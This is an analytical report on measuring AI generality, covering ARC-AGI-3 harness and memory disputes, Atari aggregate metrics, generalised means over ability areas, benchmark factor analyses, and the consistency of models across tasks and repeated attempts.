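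The Standard harness still gives a model memory that works like a notebook, and a person with severe memory loss can do a lot with a notebook if they write down the right things. Choosing what to record is a useful skill, since any long project eventually outgrows what a system can keep in view. Astra is evidently much worse at this than at using its stored reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the Standard harness but trails it slightly with the adapters, so anyone who looked only at the adapter scores would miss a real difference.

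The Standard harness also allows comparisons between companies. Each provider designs its own adapter, so a difference between two adapter scores may come from the models or the adapters. Because the stored reasoning is hidden, outsiders have to trust that the adapter contains only memory and no hints.

Retained memory looks more like an ordinary product feature than outside help. OpenAI sells the memory features as well as the model, so customers can have the same system that scored 99.9%. TNW acknowledges that the features are sold, but objects that an "assembled system" earned the score while OpenAI sells a model. The 99.9% is a fair score for that system, and the 62.7% measures how well the model does when it has to manage its own notes. A company that publishes one of these scores should also publish the other.

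Neither number shows where the skill came from. If a company trained its model on games like the public ones, as the organisers suspect happened with the earlier ARC tests, the model would do better in both harnesses.

### Testing the same harness elsewhere

Researchers can also measure how much a harness feature helps beyond ARC-AGI-3 by running the otherwise unchanged harness on unrelated tasks with and without that feature. If retaining memory is generally useful, it should also help with long programming jobs or office work. OpenAI writes that it has seen low scores on other benchmarks because a harness dropped the model's reasoning, but it gives no figures.

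Zeng and colleagues come closest to such a test. They also ran Schema on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, and on MazeBench, a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms containing 100 gems. They used GPT-6 Astra for both benchmarks.

| DiG-bench, 21 public games | Basic harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Medium effort | 11 | 19 |
| High effort | 16 | 20 |
| Maximum effort | 19 | 21 |

In MazeBench, Schema had collected 30 gems after 20,673 moves, against 23 for the same model in Codex. It finished with 33, while the median among the 50 best human players was 29. So Schema is more than a set of tricks for ARC-AGI-3. But all three benchmarks are games whose rules a player discovers by experimenting, the kind of task Schema is for. It may not help with a task such as drafting a contract, where no program can predict the outcome of each step. The DiG-bench gain also shrinks as the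 model reasons more. This may be because a model that reasons more needs less help, or because the model had already won 19 of the 21 games without Schema, leaving only two to gain.

Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of Schema and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest public games. The full harness scored 72.9%. Replacing the program with prose notes lowered the score to 58.8%, and removing the check on each move lowered it to 52.4%. These parts handle some of the careful reasoning that one might otherwise credit to the model, such as detecting failed predictions. Schema's 99.2% is therefore more of a joint result of model and harness than Astra's 99.9% is.

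If Astra itself had become far better at unfamiliar tasks in general, its scores should have risen on other tests too. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on a broad index by Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced. It improved at long office tasks and made fewer factual errors, but did worse on several other tests, including one that weights tasks by their economic value. ARC-AGI-3 may measure an ability that the index mostly misses, or OpenAI may have trained Astra heavily on similar games. Either way, the gain was much less general than a rise from 7.8% to 62.7% suggests.

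According to Faisal, the organisers pointed to the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a product of the same abilities the games test, such as planning and exploration. The proof is far more impressive than winning the games, but it came from a mathematician working with Claude, so it doesn't show how much a model can do with only a short prompt.

ARC-AGI-3 separates some smaller models that scored about the same on ARC-AGI-2. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but ARC Prize lists them at 72.44% and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The two runs may have used different harnesses, but the gap of about 70 points is larger than any difference the harness alone made for a model in the first table.

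### Are the hidden games harder?

The Foundation's documents contradict each other about which games are harder. In April, *ARC-AGI-3* described the private games, including the semi-private ones, as "significantly more difficult for both humans and AI" than the public ones. The current ARC Prize policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones and does not explain the change.

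Some results fit the April description better. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, both in the official harness. Banwait's system averaged 59.4% on the public games in one pass, far above its 16.53% in the contest, but the contest also used different scoring and a time limit shared among undisclosed games. The policy could still be right about stronger models, if the public games' hardest levels are harder for them than anything in the semi-private set. The Foundation could settle the question by publishing human results for both sets.

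The answer affects how the Foundation checks for overfitting. When it verifies a submission from the community, it accepts the result only if the public and semi-private scores are close enough:

| Benchmark | Set expected to be easier | Largest accepted difference |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Public | 10 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | About equal | 3 points |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Semi-private | 15 points |

A harness that scores 99% on the public games therefore needs at least 84% on the semi-private games. This requirement would catch a harness that only replays known solutions, but not domain-specific overfitting. Because the rule limits the gap between the two scores regardless of which is higher, it would also accept a system that scored 14 points lower on the semi-private games, even though under the policy it is expected to score higher on them.

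The Foundation also treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked. That makes sense if the public tasks are easier, because a leak would raise the semi-private score, which is the lower one. If the semi-private games are easier, as the policy now states, a leak would widen the gap. Once a system scores close to 100% on both sets, the gap closes even without a leak.

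The policy also limits each evaluation to $10,000, but all the Astra runs in the table above cost more, and one cost about $48,000. It specifies a single run with no averaging, so differences of up to one or two points between models, such as 97.5% for Gemini 4 Argon and 97.7% for Fable 5.2, may be noise.

### ARC-AGI-4

*ARC-AGI-3* defined beating the benchmark as matching human efficiency, on average, across all the private games on first contact. GPT-6 Astra has done this on the semi-private games with the adapter, but not with the Standard harness. With the adapter, it used fewer moves than the median tester on 96% of levels. The Foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, called the model "a meaningful step change" in a statement on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page. But the Foundation declined to call it AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

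Faisal reports that the Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It will test what the organisers call the invention gap, using tasks that require new ideas. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation. The Foundation will again have to decide what software a model may use. Testing a model without added software would be harder to defend for invention than for short games, because human inventors rely on notebooks, computers and years of records. A model without lasting memory would be at an even greater disadvantage.

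## How should results on many tasks be combined into one measure of generality?

An ARC-AGI-3 score is an average over dozens of games. A model can reach the same average by doing fairly well on all of them or by winning most and failing the rest, and only the first pattern supports a claim of generality. Researchers training programs to play Atari games ran into this problem in the 2010s, when average scores kept rising but the same few games remained unsolved.

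### Averages over 57 games

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) turned games for the Atari 2600 console into a test for learning programs, and a set of 57 became the standard benchmark. Points in one game mean nothing in another, so researchers usually convert them to a common scale:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100\% \times \frac{\text{program} - \text{random play}}{\text{human} - \text{random play}}$$

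A program that presses buttons at random gets 0%, and one that matches the human tester gets 100%. Scores have no upper limit, so one game can dominate the mean. MuZero, a DeepMind program from 2019, scored 27,469% on Beam Rider but did no better than random play on Venture. The 2012 paper used a different scale but had the same problem, with a method called LSH looking far better than its rivals purely because of the game Zaxxon.

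The median avoids this by using only the middle game, but it ignores the hardest games as well as the easiest. *The Reactor* (2017) points out that typical medians were already above 100%, so a program that scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge had the same median as one that scored 2,500 points. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) adds that developers can raise the median by adjusting a program's settings for the games near the median. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) gives a formula that estimates the median for all 57 games from only three of them.

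In 2020 DeepMind announced Agent57, the first learning program to beat the human baseline on every game. In the announcement, Puigdomènech and colleagues use an invented example to explain why they didn't rely on averages. Agent A scores 500% of the human baseline on eight tasks, 200% on four and 0% on eight. Agent B scores 150% on all twenty. A has a higher mean (240%) and median (200%), but B beats the human baseline on eight more tasks.

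*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) therefore adds two kinds of measure. The capped mean counts any score above 100% as 100%, so a very high score on one game can't make up for a failure on another. Low percentiles measure how a program does on its worst games. For example, the program scores at or above its fifth percentile on about 95% of games.

| Measure | Agent57 | R2D2 (bandit) | MuZero |
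|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,766% | 5,462% | 5,662% |
| Median | 1,933% | 2,358% | 2,382% |
| Capped mean | 100% | 96.9% | 89.9% |
| 10th percentile | 184% | 117% | 76% |
| 5th percentile | 117% | 93% | 0.03% |
| Games above human baseline | 57 | 54 | 51 |

Agent57 comes last of the three on the mean and the median, and first on everything else.

The last unsolved games were hard in different ways. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first points, so a program has to keep exploring without reward. In Skiing, the penalties for missed gates arrive only at the end of the run, so a program has to connect those penalties to much earlier moves. An older program, R2D2, could beat the baseline on Skiing when its designers set it to give great weight to distant rewards, but this setting worsened its results on other games. Agent57 instead learns 32 ways of playing,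 which differ in how much they explore and how much weight they give to distant rewards, and a controller learns which one suits the game.

### What Agent57 did not show

Agent57 needed 5 billion frames of play to beat the baseline on 51 games and 78 billion to beat it on Skiing. At 60 frames a second, 78 billion frames is about 41 years of continuous play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) describes a successor, MEME, that beat the baseline on all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days. Counting the games on which each program beat the baseline would give both the same score, though MEME needed far fewer frames.

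DeepMind also trained Agent57 separately on each game, so the result shows that one learning method works on 57 games, not that one trained system can play them all. None of the games were held out. Researchers had worked with them for eight years, and the team studied its changes on ten of the hardest, so the result doesn't show how well the method would do on a 58th game. Go-Explore, another program that passed the baseline on every game, relied on a way of simplifying the screen that Kapturowski and colleagues call highly specific to Atari.

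The human baseline is also harder to beat in some games than in others. On Skiing, the human score is 92% of the way from random play to the best possible score, while on Beam Rider MuZero scored 275 times the human level. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) proposed using human world records instead and sorting games into five classes, from "failing" (under 1% of the record) to "superhuman" (over 100%). It also recommended reporting scores at fixed points in training. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues instead reported each program's best average during training, which may be partly due to luck.

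### Ten areas of human ability

Atari games cover a small part of what people can do. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to cover the whole range of human thinking. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists built this theory by analysing which mental tests the same people tend to do well or badly on, and most major IQ tests now follow it.

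The definition has ten areas, each worth 10 points out of 100. Graders award the points for smaller tasks within each area, using whatever tests are best at the time.

| Area | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
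| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI score** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scores 58% in another version of the figures. Memory storage means keeping new information from recent experience, such as the plot of a film the user showed the model last weekend. Neither model got any points for it. Long prompts and search tools can partly make up for this, but Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" that hide the weakness. As in the dispute over memory in ARC-AGI-3, a grader who accepts the provider's memory software as part of the system might not give it a zero.

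In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone can use the definition to grade a newer model, but different graders may give it different scores.

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, take the result to suggest that AI is already halfway to AGI. But "halfway" implies that the remaining points are about as hard to gain as the first ones. None of the 30-point rise in the total between GPT-4 and GPT-5 came from memory storage. In a later comment on the essay, Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance of a score of 95 or more by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. However, a system could score 95 with full marks in nine areas and half marks in the tenth.

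Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a high total can hide a serious weakness. They write that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the ten area scores along with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. The total doesn't reflect this, because ten extra points in mathematics fully make up for ten missing points in memory.

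### Making weak results count for more

Compensability is the assumption that a high score in one area can make up for a low score in another. A family of averages called generalised means lets evaluators choose how much of it to allow. For *n* scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the formula is:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The generalized mean raises every score to the power *p*, averages the results, and then raises that average to the power 1/*p*. With *p* = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. With *p* = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which low scores affect strongly because it averages reciprocals, and a low score has a large reciprocal.

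At *p* = 0 the formula would divide by zero, but it approaches a definite value as *p* gets close to 0. For a small *p*, $x^p$ is approximately $1 + p\ln x$. If *L* is the average of the logarithms of the scores, then:

$$M_p \approx (1 + pL)^{1/p} \;\to\; e^{L} = (x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n)^{1/n}$$

This is the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the scores.

To see what happens as *p* falls towards minus infinity, take the lowest score, *m*, outside the bracket:

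$$M_p = m\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\frac{x_i}{m}\right)^{p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Any score above *m* gives a ratio above 1, which approaches 0 when raised to a very negative power. This leaves only the *k* tasks tied for the lowest score, so the formula becomes $m(k/n)^{1/p}$. Since 1/*p* approaches 0, the result approaches *m*. The family therefore runs from the ordinary mean down to the minimum, and lowering *p* never raises the result.

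### One profile under several measures

The consistent level, a measure based on percentiles, is easier to explain. It is the highest score a system reaches or exceeds on a stated share of the tasks. *Hadamax Encoding* plots the share of Atari games on which a program exceeds each possible score. To find the consistent level from such a curve, one picks a share and reads off the corresponding score.

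Suppose a system scores 95, 92, 90, 88, 85, 80, 75, 60, 30 and 10 on ten tasks. The table compares it with a version whose lowest score is 20 instead of 10, and with a system that scores 65 on every task.

| Measure | Original profile | Lowest score raised to 20 | 65 on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 82.5 | 82.5 | 65 |
| Arithmetic mean | 70.5 | 71.5 | 65 |
| Geometric mean | 60.3 | 64.6 | 65 |
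| Level held on 80% of tasks | 60 | 60 | 65 |
| Harmonic mean | 43.2 | 55.1 | 65 |
| Level held on 90% of tasks | 30 | 30 | 65 |
| Minimum | 10 | 20 | 65 |

The uneven system beats the even one on the median and the arithmetic mean and loses on the other measures. All of these results are valid. Someone who can choose which tasks to give the system may care most about its strengths, while someone who can't will want to know how badly it might do. Whether the lower figures should limit a claim of AGI depends on what the claim means and can't be calculated from the scores.

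The choice of measure also affects how much each improvement counts. Adding ten points to the weakest task's score raises the arithmetic mean by 1 point and the harmonic mean by 12. Adding ten points to the task with a score of 85 also raises the arithmetic mean by 1 point, but raises the harmonic mean by only 0.2.

The consistent level has the plainest meaning, since a level of 60 held on 80% of tasks means the system scored at least 60 on eight tasks out of ten. But it ignores how bad the other two results are, and the level would still be 60 if both were zero. It also depends heavily on the share, as the level drops from 60 to 30 when the share rises from 80% to 90%. An evaluator should choose the share before seeing the results and name the tasks that fall below the level.

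### Bad luck in the lowest scores

Measures based on the lowest scores tend to understate a system's ability because chance variation pushes the lowest score down. For example, a system might be able to get 70% of all possible items right on each of ten tasks. If each test has 100 items, a score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 points. The lowest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected minimum is about 63%, even though the system's true accuracy is 70% on every task. Chance has the opposite effect when a company tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score.

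| Test | Expected minimum |
|---|---|
| 10 tasks, 100 items each | 63 |
| 100 tasks, 100 items each | 58 |
| 10 tasks, 1,000 items each | 68 |

Adding tasks makes the problem worse, because each one is another chance of an unlucky score. An evaluator who tests one system on 10 tasks and another on 100 can't fairly compare their minimums. Adding items to each task reduces the bias. The consistent level has the same bias, but less of it. With ten tasks of 100 items, the expected level held on 90% of tasks is about 65, and on 80% it is 67. The arithmetic mean doesn't have this bias, and its standard error is about 1.4 points.

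An evaluator can largely avoid the bias by splitting each task's items into two halves, using the first half to find the weakest task and the second half to score it. For the perfectly even system, the expected score on the second half is 70, the correct value. If a system's true scores differ across tasks, the evaluator will sometimes pick the wrong task, so the estimate may be slightly too high.

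Noise matters most when a system's results are close together. In the worked profile, the lowest score is 10 on 100 items, with a standard error of 3 points. The next lowest score is 20 points higher, a gap too large to plausibly be explained by bad luck.

### What to do with a zero

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applies generalised means to Hendrycks and colleagues' area scores. He argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area. Because any single value of *p* would be hard to defend, he averages the results over all values from −1 to 1:

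$$\text{area measure} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

For the worked profile above, this comes to about 59. Fourati's results for the two GPT models are much lower than their arithmetic means:

| Model | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Area measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

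GPT-5's 16% at *p* = 0 can't be a true geometric mean, because the product of any set of scores that includes a zero is zero. Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, which he describes as a minimal detectable competence. The 16% matches a floor of one millionth of full marks. A floor a thousand times lower would halve it to 8%, and nothing about GPT-5 helps to decide between the two. (Fourati prints the formula with scores from 0 to 100 and a floor of 10⁻⁶. Taken literally, that would give 10%.)

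The area measure itself depends less on the floor. With a true zero, every *p* from −1 to 0 gives zero, and the other half of the range still produces about 22%. The larger problem is how sharply the measure reacts once the zero becomes a small positive score:

| GPT-5's memory storage score | Arithmetic mean | Area measure (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58% | 24% |
| 1% | 58.1% | 36% |
| 10% | 59% | 49% |
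| 30% | 61% | 56% |

Fourati presents the last case as a speculative "GPT-6" and takes the large increase as a sign of how much a bottleneck matters. But most of the increase comes from the first few percentage points of improvement. Each area's published grade is a whole number out of ten, so the smallest possible improvement, from 0 to 1, would double GPT-5's result, even though a model that remembered a tenth of what it should would still be badly forgetful.

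Fourati also supports the measure by comparing it with other tests. GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, closer to 24% than to 58%, and GPT-4's 7% on the measure is close to its 6% on a hard language benchmark. These matches are weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average of ability scores are different quantities. By February 2026 the leading ARC-AGI-2 score was 84.6%, but this doesn't imply that models' abilities had become more than three times as even.

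Fourati's general objection to the arithmetic mean is still sound. The curve of results from *p* = 1 to *p* = −1 shows how unevenly a system performs across tasks, and Fourati recommends publishing an average and a stricter measure together. When a profile includes a zero, that zero is the most useful result to publish.

### Splitting and merging areas

Each area score is itself an average of smaller scores, so the choice of how to average also arises within each area. GPT-5 got 7 points out of 10 for reasoning about new problems. It got full marks for deduction, for working out what other people know and for planning, and half marks for finding rules from examples. It got no marks for adapting to unstated rules, a skill worth one point in the whole AGI score. Fourati calculates that a weighted geometric mean of these parts would lower the area's score from 70% to 19%.

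The number of areas is also a choice. Hendrycks and colleagues count the storage and retrieval of long-term memories separately, but they could reasonably be merged into one long-term memory area, where GPT-5 would score 20%. Mathematics could also be split into its five parts, and GPT-5 would score 100% on each.

| Measure for GPT-5 | Ten areas | Memory merged (nine areas) | Mathematics split (fourteen areas) |
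|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57% | 61% | 69% |
| Geometric mean, true zero | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Level held on 90% of areas | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Minimum | 0% | 20% | 0% |

Merging the memory areas would also raise Fourati's area measure from 24% to about 54%, without any change in the model. The minimum can only rise or stay the same when areas merge, because the average of a merged area is never lower than its weakest part. The consistent level can fall, because a 90% share allows one failure among ten areas but none among nine, where eight passes make only 89%.

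Splitting mathematics into five areas raises the mean because the strong area is now counted five times. A developer could raise a model's score this way without improving the model. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory limits this by supplying the list of areas in advance, but it groups abilities by how they vary together among people, and the pattern may be different among machines. Evaluators can at least fix the areas before testing and show how much the result changes under other sensible groupings.

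### Measuring generality by difficulty

In 2021 researchers proposed a generality metric that doesn't need areas. They argued that any agent with limited resources will fail at some point, so it makes little sense to expect success on everything. They call an agent fully general if it succeeds at all tasks up to some level of difficulty, even a low one. The metric therefore separates how capable an agent is from how evenly it succeeds.

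The calculation starts with a curve, *ψ*(*h*), which gives the share of tasks of difficulty *h* that the agent solves. Capability, *Ψ*, is the area under the curve, and *H* is the average difficulty of the agent's successes, with equal weight for each level of difficulty:

$$\Psi = \int \psi(h)\,dh \qquad H = \frac{1}{\Psi}\int h\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

If an agent solves everything up to difficulty *Ψ* and nothing beyond it, then *H* is exactly half of *Ψ*. The metric measures how far the agent departs from this pattern, and generality is the reciprocal of that departure, or spread:

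$$\text{spread} = \sqrt{\Psi\,(2H - \Psi)} \qquad \text{generality} = \frac{1}{\text{spread}}$$

Suppose tasks range in difficulty from 0 to 10. One agent solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it. Its capability is 5 and *H* is 2.5, so its spread is zero and its generality is infinite. Another agent solves half of the tasks at every difficulty, perhaps because it has mastered half of the subjects and none of the others. Its capability is also 5, but *H* is 5, so its spread is 5 and its generality is 0.2. Neglected subjects therefore lower the measured generality even if no one has listed them.

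The researchers applied it to people, animals and machines. In one case, 48 people and 12 simple computer systems completed series of letters. Two of the systems, which looked for arithmetic progressions, were highly capable but less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series of the kind they were made for but missed easy ones that followed other patterns, as one would expect of systems tuned to one kind of problem.

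However, the metric needs a scale of difficulty, and the choice of scale affects the result. When the researchers compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers, the most general was a type of decision tree on one scale and a support vector machine on another. A high generality figure also means little without the capability figure, because an agent that solves only the easiest tasks can be perfectly general.

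The natural scale for a claim that a machine matches people is how difficult people find each task. Evaluators could estimate this from the share of people who fail the task or the time people need to complete it. On that scale, a system that does research mathematics but fails at tasks most people find easy would have high capability and low generality. Chollet's search for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI also concerns the low end of this scale.

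## How consistent are current models across tasks and repeated attempts?

A model may do well at one task and badly at another that people find no harder. It may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, or fail once someone rewords the instructions without changing their meaning. Researchers measure these kinds of inconsistency separately, and good results on one measure don't guarantee good results on the others.

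### Benchmark scores rise and fall together

Language models' scores on different benchmarks are more closely correlated than people's scores on different mental tests. When Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank models, the median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. For people, the average correlation between mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024).

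A common way to summarise such data is with a single number per model, chosen to explain as much of the variation in all the scores as possible. If it explained 100%, that number would be enough to work out how a model stands on every benchmark. For people, such a number typically explains 40–60%, as Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. The table compares three studies of models, including Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

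| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Created since 2023 | About half |

Krakauer's figure is probably the highest because he used only five benchmarks, two of them on mathematics. Part of it also comes from models generally improving over time, but that probably doesn't account for all the agreement between his benchmarks, because one factor still explained 77% after he removed that trend.

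Krakauer also argues that the common factor is weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024. The later group has four models, far too few to establish a trend. Four models can differ along at most three independent directions, so one factor would explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random.

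His other evidence for specialisation is that most correlations between benchmarks turn negative, averaging −0.24, once he subtracts the common factor. But the subtraction nearly guarantees this. All five benchmarks have almost the same weight in the factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score, which leaves remainders that add up to about zero for each model. Five equally variable numbers that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25.

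A 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, which the *ADELE technical blog* contrasts with Ilić's single factor. The blog attributes such conflicts partly to collections of tests that don't cover all the relevant abilities. It accompanies the "general scales" method that Lexin Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2025. They rate how much each question demands of various abilities, then estimate the level of demand a model can handle for each ability. This produces a profile of one model, whereas a factor study describes differences between models. Measurement noise also complicates factor studies. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses data on more than 4,000 models to separate differences in ability from this noise, which it describes as substantial.

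### Why one factor leaves room for large gaps

A factor analysis puts every benchmark on the same scale by subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation. This removes any difference in average score between benchmarks. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 on one test and 10, 12 and 14 on another. Both sets of scores rescale to −1, 0 and 1. The tests are then perfectly correlated and one factor explains all the variation, even though the best model scores 90 on one test and 14 on the other.

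Epoch AI's capabilities index shows the same thing in a more realistic form. The index combines 41 benchmarks into one number for each model, and Epoch AI fits a curve to show what score a model with a given number should get on each benchmark. The curve is logistic, and one can write it as:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how steeply scores rise with capability. With *C* = 160 and *a* = 0.1, the model should score 88% on a benchmark of difficulty 140 and 12% on one of difficulty 180. The same capability value predicts both scores, although they are 76 points apart.

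Such a gap counts as jaggedness only if people find the two benchmarks about equally hard, and the one that is harder for models may be harder for people too. Factor studies can't distinguish these cases because all their subjects are models. If every model were bad at something people find easy, the studies would show only that the benchmark was difficult.

The leading models differ somewhat in their strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an index score of 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 overall but 167 for software engineering. Epoch's factor analysis found a weaker second factor, on which the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude. They were relatively good at operating computers and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. This factor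 was only borderline significant, but it matches Anthropic's focus on coding agents.

Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the common factor. In what it calls the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but only the "deep" explanation gives a reason to expect success on tasks nobody has tested. Epoch proposes testing models on something unusual that they haven't trained on, which is hard to arrange without access to the training data.

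### Uneven results in late 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code to run and serve models. The gap is large for work within one company, but it isn't clear how much of it is jaggedness, because monitoring a training run may be easier for people as well as for agents.

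Some of the largest gaps in performance are between mathematics and judgement. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. The open problems are the stronger evidence because nobody could have trained a model on their answers.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs in which the researchers strongly preferred one proposal. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

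In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With 92 pairs, a model that only guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, so a score a little below chance doesn't show that a model's judgement is worse than guessing. Still, the results give no sign that models so strong at mathematics have caught up with human researchers on this task. But the test measures agreement with a particular group of experts, and a model could have defensible views that differ from theirs.

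METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found a similar divide. Its update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks to its earlier collection. Models asked to design new AI evaluations produced none that METR's staff considered useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises press coverage of the results.

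Current models likely perform unevenly across tasks because of how developers train them. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers, so it works best where a program can check them, as in coding and mathematics. It works less well for tasks such as choosing a research direction, where nobody can quickly check whether the choice was good.

Models also seem to be worse at ordinary office work than you would expect from their benchmark scores. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. That standard is demanding, and a model can be very useful without meeting it, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model at the top of the index is competent at a particular job.

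### Succeeding every time

A single score also hides how a model's results vary between attempts. In 2024, Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of this called pass^k with τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers, such as changing a booking. If the agent has probability $p_t$ of succeeding at task *t* on each independent attempt, and there are *T* tasks, then:

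$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k}$$

The pass^*k* metric is the chance that all *k* attempts at a randomly chosen task succeed. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded eight times in a row on fewer than a quarter of the shopping tasks in their benchmark.

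Researchers don't know the true probabilities, so they estimate pass^k from repeated runs. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes:

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With four successes in five runs, for example, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%.

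An average success rate can't show whether an agent fails at random or always fails the same tasks. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance on every task, while another always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth:

| Measure | 90% chance on every task | Always solves nine tasks in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight attempts | Almost 100% | 90% |
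| Eight successes in eight attempts | 43% | 90% |

The first agent is better for work whose results are easy to check, because it can try again until it succeeds, but the second is better when nobody checks, because its users can learn which tasks not to give it.

This helps to explain how models can solve open problems in mathematics and still be unreliable assistants. An open problem only has to be solved once, and a proof checker can reject the failed attempts, but a customer service agent has to get each refund right the first time. Mathematical results still need checking. In October 2026 OpenAI published a collection of results from an internal model. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that a day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

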